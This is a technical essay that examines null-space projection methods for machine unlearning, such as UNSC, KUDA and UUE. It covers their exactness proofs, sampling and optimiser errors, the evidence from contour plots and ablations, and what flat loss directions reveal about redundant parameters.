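Chen and colleagues' theorem that UNSC barely changes the retained loss relies on the first-order Taylor term being zero. For one layer and one retained example, this term is the sum of the products of matching entries in the weight change ΔW and the gradient δrᵀ. The sum equals δ·(ΔW r), which is zero because ΔW r = 0.

This is a little stronger than the zero gradient at a minimum, since the term vanishes for each retained example, not just on average. But the theorem omits the higher-order terms and includes no limit on the size of the update.

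If the condition ΔW r = 0 holds exactly for every retained input at every layer, the network's outputs on the retained data do not change, however far the weights move. Wang and colleagues proved this layer by layer in 2021.

Let r₁ be a retained example, and let rₗ be the input to layer l, so that rₗ₊₁ = φₗ(Wₗrₗ), where φₗ is the fixed function that follows the weights Wₗ. Suppose we replace every Wₗ by Wₗ + tΔWₗ, for any number t, and write r′ₗ for the input to layer l in the changed network.

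- The first layer receives the same example in both networks, so r′₁ = r₁.
- If r′ₗ = rₗ at some layer, then (Wₗ + tΔWₗ)r′ₗ = Wₗrₗ + tΔWₗrₗ = Wₗrₗ. Applying φₗ to both sides gives r′ₗ₊₁ = rₗ₊₁.

By induction, every activation is the same in both networks, including the output. The loss is therefore constant in t, and all its derivatives along this direction, including the curvature, are zero. The proof doesn't depend on the step size, on being at a minimum or on the choice of loss function. It also covers networks with skip connections and attention, as long as the only parts that change are weight matrices that satisfy the condition on all their inputs.

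The proof also shows that computing the null space once is enough if every step satisfies the condition exactly. The retained examples then produce the same inputs to every layer throughout unlearning, so recomputing the null space would give the same result. If the null space is approximate, errors in early layers change the inputs to later ones, and the original null space gradually becomes less accurate. Chen and colleagues keep the null space fixed during unlearning, cite their experiments in support, and leave repeated updates to future work.

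If the condition holds exactly, a contour plot on the same retained data must be level, so it tests nothing. The plot is useful for showing how much the approximations matter over the distance plotted.

### What breaks exactness

Exact null spaces are uncommon because a layer with d inputs has one only if the retained inputs span fewer than d dimensions, and a large, varied dataset often spans all d. Wang and colleagues call it unrealistic to guarantee singular values of exactly zero. Researchers therefore treat directions with small singular values as if they were null. Moving a neuron's weights one unit along a singular direction of the retained inputs changes its outputs on those inputs by amounts whose squares add up to the squared singular value, so a small singular value means a small change at that layer.

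Wang and colleagues accept directions whose singular value in C is at most a times the smallest one. They split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, into ten tasks. With a = 10, the accepted directions contained at most 1.3% of the inputs' squared size in the four layers shown, but accuracy on earlier tasks still fell by 1.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.98 points with a = 50. On 25 tasks from a harder image collection, raising a from 10 to 50 increased the drop in accuracy from 6.05 to 11.57 points.

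Saha and colleagues measured ΔW r directly in their own method. When they raised the cut-off, the values clustered more tightly around zero and the network forgot less. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) reduced the losses of Wang and colleagues' method by 0.4 to 2.6 points. It used a null space shared between earlier and current tasks, together with distillation, which trains a network to imitate another's outputs.

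Sampling introduces a different error, since a direction can look null only because too few examples were sampled. When UNSC forgets one class out of ten, it samples 256 examples from each of the other nine, or 2,304 in total. In a fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs, these can span at most 2,304 dimensions, so at least 1,792 directions will appear exactly null, even if thousands of other retained examples have components along them. The problem is smaller in convolutional layers because each image supplies many patches.

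In the three-weight model, moving along the supposedly null direction can raise the loss on an example outside the sample. Suppose that the retained data also include the input (1, 0, 0.1) with correct answer 1.1, which the model fits at the start. Its loss on the plane is (β + 0.1α)². Along the supposedly null direction, where β = 0, this loss is 0.01 at α = 1 and 1 at α = 10. A plot of the loss on the two sampled examples stays at zero along this direction. The first-order argument does not reveal this increase either, since the gradient of the missing example's loss is also zero at the start.

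If this input were added to the sample, the three inputs would span all three dimensions, leaving no exact null space. The weakest direction, roughly (−0.05, 0, 1), would account for about 0.17% of the inputs' squared size, so a cut-off of 0.97 on squared size would still treat it as null. Moving a distance α along this direction would raise the average loss on the three examples by about 0.0017α², or 0.17 at α = 10. Because the sample would be complete, this error would come entirely from truncation.

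The sample also doesn't include test examples or the inputs users will supply later. These may resemble the retained training data closely enough that their outputs change little, but the proof doesn't cover them.

Changes to other parameters can alter the loss even when every weight change is exactly null. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its result, so changing it alone shifts that result on every example. Saha and colleagues use networks without biases and keep the batch normalisation parameters fixed after the first task. Wang and colleagues let those parameters change but penalise the changes, which limits the effect on the loss without ruling it out. Batch normalisation also records means and variances, and if the network updates these while it processes forget examples, its outputs on retained examples can change.

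The optimiser can also undo the projection. Adam, a common choice for training large models, divides each entry of an update by a running estimate of that entry's typical gradient size. For example, if the retained input is (1, 2), the projected gradient (2, −1) is perpendicular to it. Adam's first step rescales both entries to the same size, giving a multiple of (1, −1), which is not perpendicular to the input. Wang and colleagues avoid this by projecting the update after Adam has computed it. Chen and colleagues use stochastic gradient descent, which applies one learning rate to all entries.

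In *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in methods that remove only part of the gradient along protected directions. If a method removes half of the gradient along those directions, Adam's estimate of the gradient's size there also falls by about half, and dividing by the smaller estimate roughly doubles the step. They measured a factor of 2.14 in a language model with 256 million parameters.

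The practical effect was large when Hu and colleagues trained the model on eight text domains with strongly overlapping gradients. Existing projection methods had forgetting scores of 12.5 to 12.8, barely better than 13.2 with no protection. Computing Adam's divisor from the original gradient instead made forgetting worse, at 14.1, when the projection strength was fixed. When they also reduced the strength as the overlap grew, the score fell to 9.4.

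### Null-space unlearning in language models

Between 2025 and 2026, researchers applied the same calculation to large language models. An exact null space is particularly restrictive for these models because text about forbidden and permitted subjects shares words, grammar and much of the model's internal processing.

In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) change only the last weight matrix of the feed-forward block in each of several selected layers. They regard this matrix as central to how the model retrieves stored facts. Their forgetting loss pushes the model's internal representation of the forget text away from its original position. To protect other abilities, they collect the inputs each matrix receives when the model processes a random portion of the retained text, compute their covariance as Wang and colleagues do, and project the gradients.

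They argue that a strict null space would also block many of the changes needed for forgetting, so they accept every direction whose singular value is below a threshold τ. To choose τ, they set the forgetting pressure very high and lower the threshold until a combined forgetting score drops below 0.9. In their example this happens at 0.001, so they set τ slightly higher, at 0.002. After fixing τ, they adjust the forgetting pressure to balance removal against retention. Because τ is chosen to allow enough forgetting, this procedure does not guarantee that changes along the accepted directions are harmless.

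The scores on retained knowledge are consistent with a relaxed constraint. On the MUSE benchmark, Fang and colleagues removed a model's knowledge of text from the Harry Potter books and, in a separate test, from BBC news articles. The score on related knowledge that the model should keep fell from 67.0 to 62.0 for the books and from 55.0 to 53.1 for the news articles. Most competing methods caused larger drops, but these results still fall somewhat short of exact invariance.

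Projection is also used outside unlearning. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train models to refuse harmful requests without losing general abilities, treating eigenvalues up to 0.0005 as zero. This threshold is lower than the 0.002 in KUDA but not necessarily stricter, because the eigenvalues depend on the scale of the model's activations. Doubling all the inputs to a layer multiplies the eigenvalues of their covariance by four.

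Two other methods build the restriction into low-rank adaptation, a common way to adjust large models by training fewer parameters. Low-rank adaptation keeps the original matrix W fixed and learns a change BA, where A and B are much smaller matrices. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space-Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning*, use this approach in models that process both images and text. They set the rows of A to the weakest directions of the retained inputs, freeze A and train only B. A retained input r then gives Ar ≈ 0, so BAr is also small as long as B doesn't grow too large. The method takes a fixed number of the weakest directions, regardless of how strong they are.

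Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, train both matrices but place a projector in front of them:

ΔW = s·BAP,

where s is a fixed scaling factor. P removes the protected part of the input before A and B act on it, so the change gives zero on the protected directions whatever values A and B take. Adam can rescale the updates to A and B without breaking this property, which is an advantage over projecting the gradient.

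However, the protected subspace is small. It has at most 128 directions per weight matrix, and the method keeps only enough of them to cover 90% of their total squared size. By comparison, the internal representations in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models Ju and colleagues used, have 4,096 dimensions. Each retained example also contributes only one vector, taken at the end of the prompt or the whole text, whereas the learned change acts on every word or word fragment. The exact proof would need ΔW r = 0 at every position that can influence the output. Ju and colleagues therefore make the weaker claim, based on a local first-order analysis, that the projector reduces interference with retained behaviour.

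In their experiments on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors, the projector helped the model keep its retained knowledge, but the main reason the model kept it was continued training on retained data. They measured how closely the model's answers to retained questions overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.980 before unlearning and 0.963 after it. Without the projector, the score after unlearning was 0.902. With the projector but without the part of the training loss that rewards correct answers on retained examples, it was 0.297. If the projector had used an exact null space covering those examples, removing that part of the loss could not have changed the answers.

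## The published contour test and what it measured

Chen and colleagues tested UNSC's null space by shifting a trained classifier's weights along two directions, one inside the null space of the retained data and one outside it. The loss on the retained classes rose along the direction outside the null space and stayed about level along the one inside it. They also ran unlearning with and without projecting into the null space, which tests more directly whether the projection protects retained data.

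For each plot, Chen and colleagues chose a class at random to forget and computed the null space of the remaining classes. They then added a vector with two components to the weights and measured the loss on test images of the remaining classes. If n is the component inside the null space and s the one outside it, they plotted

f(α, β) = L_test(θ* + αn + βs).

Chen and colleagues plotted loss contours for four image classifiers: AllCNN on CIFAR-10, VGG-11 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), AlexNet on FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes), and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The conference version of the paper prints only the CIFAR-10 plot, and a longer version adds the other three. All four plots show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning within the null space does not affect the model's performance on the remaining samples.

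### Missing details

The axes show "scaled coefficients", but Chen and colleagues do not state how long one unit is relative to the weight change from unlearning. For CIFAR-10, they unlearn for 25 passes through the deleted class's roughly 4,500 training images in batches of 512, which takes about 225 updates. The plot does not mark where the sum of those updates would fall. In the three-weight model, the retained example missing from the sample has a loss of 0.01α² along the supposedly null direction. The unlearning step there has length 1, so a plot that stopped at 0.1 would show at most a hundredth of the loss that the step causes.

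They also do not explain how they chose the outside component. It could be a random vector with its null-space part removed, a leading direction of the retained inputs, or part of an unlearning gradient, and each would give a different slope. If the component is perpendicular to the null space, it lies entirely among the directions in which the retained inputs are large. A steep rise in loss along it is then about as predictable as a level loss along n, so the contrast between the axes is weak evidence of how n compares with an ordinary direction.

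They also don't say how many directions they tried. A null space can have thousands of dimensions, and each plot shows one direction from it. They don't publish a contour plot of the loss on the forget data, so readers cannot tell whether moving along n makes the network forget anything. Readers may be able to answer some of these questions from the released code, but the code can't replace the missing plot.

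### Why the loss could have risen

The published test measured the loss on test images that were not used to compute the null space. This made it harder to pass than a test on the sampled training inputs, where the loss would almost certainly have stayed level.

The approximation could have failed because of the small sample, the cut-off or errors that build up from layer to layer. The level contours are therefore evidence that it also holds for new images of the same classes, at least for the direction and distance plotted.

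The contour test was probably harder to pass for AlexNet and VGG-11 than for AllCNN. Unlike AllCNN, they have fully connected layers, where a small sample causes more trouble. Their plots, which appear only in the longer version, are therefore a useful addition.

### Unlearning with and without the projection

Chen and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes one part of a method to measure its effect. They tested random relabelling, which trains the network on the forget images with random labels, with and without the projection. They also ran the full UNSC method, which replaces the random labels with the most plausible remaining class. They trained the network to forget one class from each dataset, or ten classes from CIFAR-100.

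On FashionMNIST, random relabelling cut accuracy on the retained classes from 93.58% to 86.30% without the projection and to 93.30% with it. On CIFAR-10, retained-class accuracy fell from 92.10% to 82.88% without the projection and rose to 92.71% with it. The projection did not prevent forgetting. Accuracy on the deleted class was 1.57% on FashionMNIST and 2.10% on CIFAR-10 with the projection, compared with 0.90% and 3.30% without it.

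Changing the labels mattered less than the projection. In the same experiments, the full method, UNSC, reached 95.23% on FashionMNIST and 93.09% on CIFAR-10. The projection therefore accounts for 7.0 of the 8.9 points between plain random relabelling and UNSC on FashionMNIST, and for 9.8 of the 10.2 points on CIFAR-10.

The table gives percentage accuracy on retained classes, then on deleted classes. The random relabelling figures come from the ablations. The rest come from the main comparison, where UNSC's CIFAR-10 result is slightly lower than in the ablations.

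| Dataset | Original | Random relabelling, no projection | UNSC | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 93.58 / 80.97 | 86.30 / 0.90 | 95.23 / 0.67 | 95.19 / 0 |
| SVHN | 95.52 / 91.30 | 75.87 / 1.17 | 95.74 / 0 | 95.56 / 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.10 / 79.93 | 82.88 / 3.30 | 92.77 / 0.70 | 93.22 / 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.36 / 72.07 | 37.63 / 5.27 | 76.16 / 1.80 | 75.77 / 0 |

The gap between random relabelling and UNSC is about 20 points on SVHN and about 39 points on CIFAR-100. This gap combines the effects of the projection and the better labels.

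The size of the benefit is less certain than it appears in the table, because the random-relabelling baseline changes between experiments. The baseline retains 86.30% on FashionMNIST in the ablation but 91.50% in the main comparison. On CIFAR-100 it retains 37.63% and 24.58%, respectively. Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference. The projection's benefit on FashionMNIST shrinks from 7.0 points to 1.8 when measured against the 91.50% baseline.

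Step length is also a confounder, because projecting a gradient removes part of it and so shortens the step at the same learning rate. Some of the protection might come from changing the weights less, regardless of direction. Projecting into a random subspace would test this, since it also shortens the step but the subspace is chosen without using the retained data.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran this control in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation*, a follow-up to UNSC for cases where the retained data are no longer available. Their method alters forget images until the network assigns them to other classes, then uses them to estimate which directions to protect. On SVHN, retained accuracy was 80.41% after random relabelling without a projection. Projecting into a random subspace lowered it to 59.08%, while projecting based on the altered images kept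 it at 95.01%. All three versions reduced accuracy on the deleted class to below 6%.

This is good evidence that the choice of subspace matters and that removing just any part of the gradient is not enough. Oddly, the random subspace did much worse than no projection. The follow-up does not explain this or give the random subspace's dimension, so the two projections may have allowed updates of different lengths. The follow-up also contains no contour plot.

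### Comparison with retraining

Averaged over three runs, UNSC's retained accuracy is close to that of a retrained model on all four datasets, ranging from 0.45 points lower on CIFAR-10 to 0.39 points higher on CIFAR-100. The 0.04-point difference on FashionMNIST is much smaller than the variation between runs.

Chen and colleagues emphasise that UNSC also beats the original model. Part of this gain is expected, because some retained images that the original model mistook for the deleted class can now be classified correctly. Retraining also raised accuracy on every dataset, so the retrained model is the better baseline for measuring gains as well as damage.

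The gain in accuracy also makes the contour plots harder to interpret. Accuracy on the retained test images can rise only if unlearning changes the network's outputs on some of them. On FashionMNIST it rose by 1.65 points, so the network must have changed its answer on at least 1.65% of those images. When Chen and colleagues deleted 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, accuracy on the other 50 rose from 73.73% to 79.64%, compared with 76.80% after retraining.

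The effect of the substitute labels supports the same conclusion. If the null space were exact and covered the test images, the labels chosen for the forget data could not affect the answers on retained images. Yet replacing random labels with plausible ones raised retained accuracy on FashionMNIST by 1.93 points. Perhaps the real update went further than the plots did, moved in a different direction, or changed many answers while barely changing the average loss. The changes were beneficial on average, so they are not a sign of over-unlearning, but a level loss should not be taken to mean that the network's behaviour is unchanged.

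The main comparison also shows that a network can keep high retained accuracy without a null space. Fisher forgetting, which uses an estimate of how much each weight matters, had a retained accuracy of 95.11% on FashionMNIST, 95.72% on SVHN and 92.54% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as UNSC. On CIFAR-100 its retained accuracy was only 49.23%, and the other competing methods did worse, so CIFAR-100 gives the strongest evidence for UNSC's advantage over other methods.

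### Removing the projector from a language model

Another ablation tests the same idea in language models. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced UUE, which keeps the original weights fixed and inserts a square matrix U after the feed-forward block in several layers. U starts as the identity matrix, so at first it changes nothing. The method then adds an update E that pushes the model's internal representations of the forget text away from those that favour the original answers.

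To protect retained text, UUE collects its representations at the same point as the columns of a matrix H and computes HHᵀ. It allows E to act only along eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below a threshold γ. This gives the bound

‖EH‖ ≤ √γ · ‖E‖.

With the chosen threshold of 0.01, an update of length 1 can change the sampled retained representations by at most 0.1, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. UNSC's theorem contains no comparable statement about distance. But the bound covers only one layer and the sampled text, and it does not show how much a change of 0.1 affects the model's answers.

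For the ablation, Wang and colleagues replaced the projector with the identity matrix, which allows E to act in every direction, and left the rest of the method unchanged. They tested this on Phi-1.5, a small language model, with the task of forgetting 1% of the fictitious authors in TOFU. The model's general utility fell substantially, as did the overlap between its answers and the correct ones on retained questions. It also matched a retrained model less closely on the forget questions, so removing the restriction did not improve forgetting.

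They then varied the threshold and the layers they edited. In the table, utility is TOFU's combined score for retained and general knowledge, and the other two columns measure overlap with the correct answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Utility | Retained overlap | Forget overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.521 | 0.929 | 0.953 |
| Retrained model | 0.499 | 0.932 | 0.438 |
| UUE, γ = 0.01, layers 10–15 | 0.520 | 0.923 | 0.318 |
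| γ = 0.001 | 0.521 | 0.923 | 0.332 |
| γ = 0.1 | 0.504 | 0.908 | 0.315 |
| Layers 1–6 | 0.458 | 0.672 | 0.392 |
| Layers 18–23 | 0.517 | 0.920 | 0.655 |

Changing the threshold a hundredfold made little difference, but the choice of layers mattered a lot. Editing the early layers cut retained overlap to 0.672, even though the method applied the same null-space rule there. Wang and colleagues suggest that changes in early layers spread through all the later ones. Another possibility is that the representations in early layers are smaller, so a fixed threshold protects fewer directions. A contour plot should therefore be labeled with the layers that were changed, since a direction can pass the same numerical test in two layers but do far more harm in one of them.

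Wang and colleagues also tried building the projector from less general Wikipedia text. Utility and retained overlap stayed roughly stable under moderate cuts but got worse when little text was left, while forget overlap hardly changed. With less text, the projector misses some directions. The remaining eigenvalues also shrink, because HHᵀ sums contributions from every word or word fragment, so more of them fall below a fixed threshold and the projector lets more directions through. A contour plot computed only on the sampled text could stay level under all these cuts and fail to show the damage on other text.

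Even with ample text, the protection may not extend to related subjects. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, using Wikipedia text as the retained data. The model's accuracy fell from 64.5% to 37.0% on the hazardous biology questions, but it also fell from 60.8% to 48.7% on harmless exam questions, most of them from related subjects.

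Ju and colleagues' projector was also not enough on its own to preserve everything. Without training on retained answers, their model scored zero on TOFU utility, compared with 0.686 for the full method. The score is a harmonic mean, so one component near zero is enough to produce this result.

### Controls for a contour plot

The most useful addition to UNSC's plots would be the actual unlearning update, or at least a mark showing its length. The plots should also show the loss along a random direction over the same distance. The loss of a trained network has almost no curvature in many directions, so if it also stays level along the random one, the plot gives no reason to attribute the flatness to the null space. Random subspaces of the same dimension, as in the SVHN ablation, would test this further.

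Plotting several directions from the null space would also help, but random ones can miss a rare harmful direction. Suppose a null space has 1,000 dimensions, with a curvature of 100 along one axis and zero along the others. The curvature along a random direction averages 0.1, so moving a distance of 1 adds an average of 0.05 to the loss. Moving the same distance along the harmful axis adds 50. An unlearning gradient could point largely along that axis, since it is not random. Researchers can search for the worst direction with the Hessian–vector products described earlier, by applying the projector before and after each multiplication by the Hessian.

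The same plane should also show the loss on forget data. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a simpler forgetting objective with the same kind of projector had a retained overlap of 0.905, close to UUE's 0.923, but a forget overlap of 0.710, compared with UUE's 0.318. A plot of retained loss alone would barely show this difference.

The contour plot could also show much of the ablation. Let Δ be the total weight change from unlearning without a projection. It splits into PΔ, the part inside the null space, and Δ − PΔ, the part outside. With these as the two axes, the original model is at (0, 0) and the model unlearned without a projection is at (1, 1). The point (1, 0) keeps only the supposedly harmless part of the update, and (0, 1) keeps only the rest.

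In the three-weight model, unlearning without the projector changes the weights by (−1/3, −1/3, −2/3). The inside part of this change is (0, 0, −2/3) and the outside part is (−1/3, −1/3, 0). At (1, 1), which applies both parts, the output on the forget input falls from 5 to 3 and the average retained loss is 1/9. At (1, 0), which applies only the inside part, the output falls to about 3.67, so two thirds of the forgetting occurs while the loss on the two retained examples stays at zero. At (0, 1), which applies only the outside part, the output falls to about 4.33 and the average retained loss is 1/9.

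In a large network, projected unlearning would not end exactly at (1, 0), because the gradients depend on the path the weights take. The model it produces will usually lie off this plane, so researchers would need to report that model's losses separately.

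## What a flat direction shows about redundant parameters

A level loss along a direction suggests, but doesn't prove, that the network has parameters it doesn't need. The loss can be level for several reasons, most of which depend on the data used to make the plot. A direction can also be flat even when the network needs every weight that changes along it.

### Why trained networks have flat directions

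Some flat directions exist because a network has more parameters than training examples. Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, considers a network with N parameters and one output. Holding the output fixed on one example removes at most one dimension, so k examples leave at least N − k directions along which no training output changes to first order. A network with 2,181 parameters and 1,000 examples has at least 1,181 such directions. Language models usually train on far more text than they have parameters, so this count does not guarantee that they have any.

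Extra flat directions appear when different examples constrain the parameters in the same way. Hebbar expects two examples to do this when an early layer discards the information that distinguishes them, because all later layers then process them alike.

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes three structures in a network that produce flat directions. One is linear dependence between the activations in a layer. Suppose two neurons have activations h₁ and h₂, and the output is a₁h₁ + a₂h₂. If h₂ = 2h₁ on every example, the output is (a₁ + 2a₂)h₁, and adding any multiple of (2, −1) to (a₁, a₂) leaves the output unchanged. Each such dependence gives one flat direction for every neuron in the next layer. UNSC's null space consists of directions of this kind.

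The slopes of the output with respect to a layer's results, called the Jacobian, can also be linearly dependent. For example, two neurons might compute w₁x and w₂x, and the later layers might use only their sum. Raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount then changes both neurons' values but not the output.

If the output's slopes with respect to the parameters are linearly dependent, the loss has zero curvature along some direction at a perfect fit, but Bushnaq and colleagues warn that it can still change at higher order. For example, if the output is w₁x + (w₂x)² and w₂ starts at zero, the output's slope with respect to w₂ is zero on every example. But changing w₂ by t shifts the output by t²x², which raises the squared error from zero to t⁴x⁴.

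When ReLU neurons are active on exactly the same examples, there are more ways to change their weights without changing the network's output on those examples. Suppose the output is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), and x₁ and x₂ always have the same sign in the data. One can add t·x₂ to the first neuron's input and reduce the second neuron's outgoing weight from 1 to 1 − t. For any t ≥ 0, the output stays the same on all the data. At t = 1, the second neuron contributes nothing, but on a new input (1, −1), the original network outputs 1 and the changed one outputs 0. The rescaling symmetry described earlier is the special case of one neuron paired with itself, and it holds for every input.

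These dependencies are rarely exact in real networks, so a plot can look flat even though the curvature isn't zero. For example, if the inputs to an output neuron have a root mean square size of 0.01 along some direction, moving its weights a distance of 10 along that direction raises the average squared error from zero to only about 0.01.

A contour plot alone cannot distinguish these causes. Plotting the loss on very different data would help, since only a symmetry guarantees that the loss stays flat there. Recording the network's internal activations would also help, because they stay fixed along a null-space direction but usually change when the flatness comes from the Jacobian or from matching ReLUs. Null-space methods therefore find only some of the flat directions.

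### Idle on average but needed by some examples

UNSC's results suggested that an average loss can stay level while the network's answers change. This happens, for example, if a step raises the loss on one example by 0.1 and lowers it on another by 0.1. To detect such changes, Bushnaq and colleagues propose a behavioural loss,

L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σ ‖f_θ(xᵢ) − f_θ*(xᵢ)‖²,

where f_θ* is the original network and f_θ the changed one. It is zero only if every output on the data stays the same. Its minimum is at the original network by definition, so one can use it even if training stopped before reaching a minimum. For UNSC, a plot of this loss could show whether answers on retained images change along the plotted direction.

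However, the behavioural loss is an average, so it can hide large changes on rare examples. Suppose the curvature along a direction is 100 for one example in 10,000 and zero for the others. The average curvature is then 0.01. To second order, a step of length 1 adds 0.005 to the average loss but 50 to the loss on that one example.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) argue that networks store memorised data in flat directions like this one. Earlier studies found that the loss on an individual memorised example is sharply curved. But the sharp directions differ from example to example, so each looks flat when curvature is averaged over the dataset. Directions that many examples share remain curved. Merullo and colleagues say that the individual directions largely cancel out, but it would be more accurate to say that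 they are diluted, because the matrix they average contains no negative curvature to cancel the positive.

They estimated curvature with K-FAC, an approximation that needs only two sets of vectors for each weight matrix: the inputs a to the layer and the gradients g of the loss with respect to its outputs. They collected these from about 20 million tokens (words or word fragments). For unit vectors u and v, the weight change uvᵀ makes the layer's output move along u in response to inputs along v. Its average curvature is roughly

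E[(u·g)² (v·a)²] ≈ E[(u·g)²] · E[(v·a)²],

where E is the average over the data. The product is small if the inputs barely extend along v, or if the loss barely depends on the output along u. These conditions are approximate versions of dependent activations and dependent Jacobians.

K-FAC treats the two factors as independent, which makes rarely used directions look even flatter. If both factors for a direction are zero on all but one in 10,000 examples, the true average is multiplied by 1/10,000 once, but the approximation is multiplied by it twice.

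Merullo and colleagues then edited the seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, a language model with public training data. In three of its 32 layers, they rewrote two weight matrices, each as a sum of these directions. They kept enough of the most curved directions to account for 60% of the estimated curvature and deleted the rest.

To measure memorisation, they gave the model 64 tokens from a training document and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. On test passages that the original model had memorised, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of historical quotations, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

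| Task | Performance after the edit, relative to the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recitation of memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model reproduced every step of the original's reasoning but then added 20 + 80 + 160 and got 220 instead of 260. It also lost more accuracy on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original, while accuracy on naming a country's largest city barely changed. So the deleted directions were nearly redundant for logical reasoning, but not for arithmetic or uncommon facts.

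The deleted directions were not quite flat for ordinary text either. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose from 19.04 to 22.84 on general text, so the loss rose by about 0.18. This is unsurprising, because the edit moved the weights along many directions at once. Each had low curvature, but together they held up to 40% of the estimated curvature in the edited matrices.

The recitation scores alone don't show that curvature is the best guide to what to delete. Merullo and colleagues also tried deleting the weakest singular directions of the weight matrices, which they found without using any data. This cut recitation to 3.0% on the training passages and 17.5% on the quotations, with slightly lower perplexity.

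An experiment with image classifiers gives better support for using curvature. Merullo and colleagues trained a classifier on images, 10% of which had random labels that it could learn only by memorising. After either kind of edit, the classifier gave the memorised label for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% after the curvature edit, but only to 67.8% after the other edit.

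It is less clear why arithmetic depends on the low-curvature directions. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised individual sums, but acknowledge that these directions could instead contain a precise and sophisticated method that few inputs use. Either way, an unlearning update that is harmless for the average retained example can damage uncommon skills. Separate contour plots for arithmetic, rare facts and other small groups of retained data would make this damage easier to see.

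### Why a flat direction is not a removable weight

Most flat directions change many weights at once, and the loss stays the same only if those weights change in the right proportions. In the example with h₂ = 2h₁, suppose a₁ and a₂ are both 1, so the output is 3h₁. The direction (2, −1) is flat, but deleting a₁ alone reduces the output to 2h₁, and deleting a₂ alone reduces it to h₁.

One can still use the flat direction to remove a weight. Moving one step along it changes (1, 1) to (3, 0), which makes a₂ unnecessary because a₁ now includes its contribution. Moving half a step the other way gives (0, 1.5) and makes a₁ unnecessary instead. Deleting both would leave no output, so this flat direction allows the removal of only one weight.

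Bushnaq and colleagues generalise this to whole layers. If a layer's activations span fewer dimensions than it has neurons, one can disconnect the surplus neurons and adjust the remaining weights so that the next layer receives the same signals on all the training data. This adjustment is essential, so a flat contour is not evidence that one could set the weights involved to zero without it.

Deleting a direction may not shrink the network either. The curvature edit by Merullo and colleagues removed many directions from each matrix, but the edited matrices kept full rank, so each still took as many numbers to store as before.

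A flat direction sometimes contains nothing to delete. Bushnaq and colleagues note that weight decay pushes the weights towards zero along directions that do not affect the training outputs. The network then does not respond to inputs along those directions, even if such inputs appear later. An unlearning update that moves the weights along one of them could introduce a response, although the retained loss would look level throughout.

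### Counting flat directions

A two-dimensional plot cannot show how many flat directions a network has. If the loss is flat along one axis and curved along the other, a network with 1,000 parameters could have as few as one flat direction or as many as 999.

The simplest way to count the directions with zero curvature is to subtract the rank of the Hessian (the number of its non-zero eigenvalues) from the number of parameters. Hebbar originally argued that, at any local minimum, this rank equals the number of independent constraints that the training examples place on the parameters. In replies to readers, Hebbar confirmed this for networks that fit a regression task perfectly, but acknowledged that it can fail at other minima.

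Rank has two practical weaknesses. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so someone must choose a cut-off, and zero curvature does not guarantee a constant loss. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, avoid a sharp cut-off by using effective dimensionality,

N_eff = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + z),

where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian and z is a positive constant. An eigenvalue much larger than z adds almost 1 to the total, and one much smaller adds almost 0. The result approximates the number of directions that the data have determined. For eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01, it is 1.5 with z = 1 but 2.9 with z = 0.001, so a reported value means little without z.

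Maddox and colleagues tested how changes along the undetermined directions affect the loss of a small classifier with 2,181 parameters. They trained it on 1,000 points arranged in a two-dimensional spiral, a problem small enough that they could compute every eigenvector. They then plotted the loss on a plane within the span of the 2,000 least determined directions. The loss appeared constant at first, but it rose when the changes were much longer than the trained parameter vector.

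Moving the parameters about 10 in a random direction among the 500 flattest left all the classifier's labels unchanged, including those for inputs between the training points. A step of only 0.1 within the three most curved directions visibly changed the boundary between the classes.

This is direct evidence that a network can have many directions that hardly affect its decisions. But the probabilities can change even when the labels don't, and a random choice of direction can miss a rare harmful one, as in the null-space example earlier. The inputs were also only two-dimensional, so 1,000 points covered the relevant region well. With photographs or text, new inputs can differ from the training data in many more ways.

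Rescaling a network's weights can change its effective dimensionality without changing the function it computes, as with the sharpness measures discussed earlier. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare only models with the same parameterisation.

The local learning coefficient avoids this problem because it does not change under smooth, reversible reparameterization. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) defines it through the volume V(ε) of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) usually shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the coefficient.

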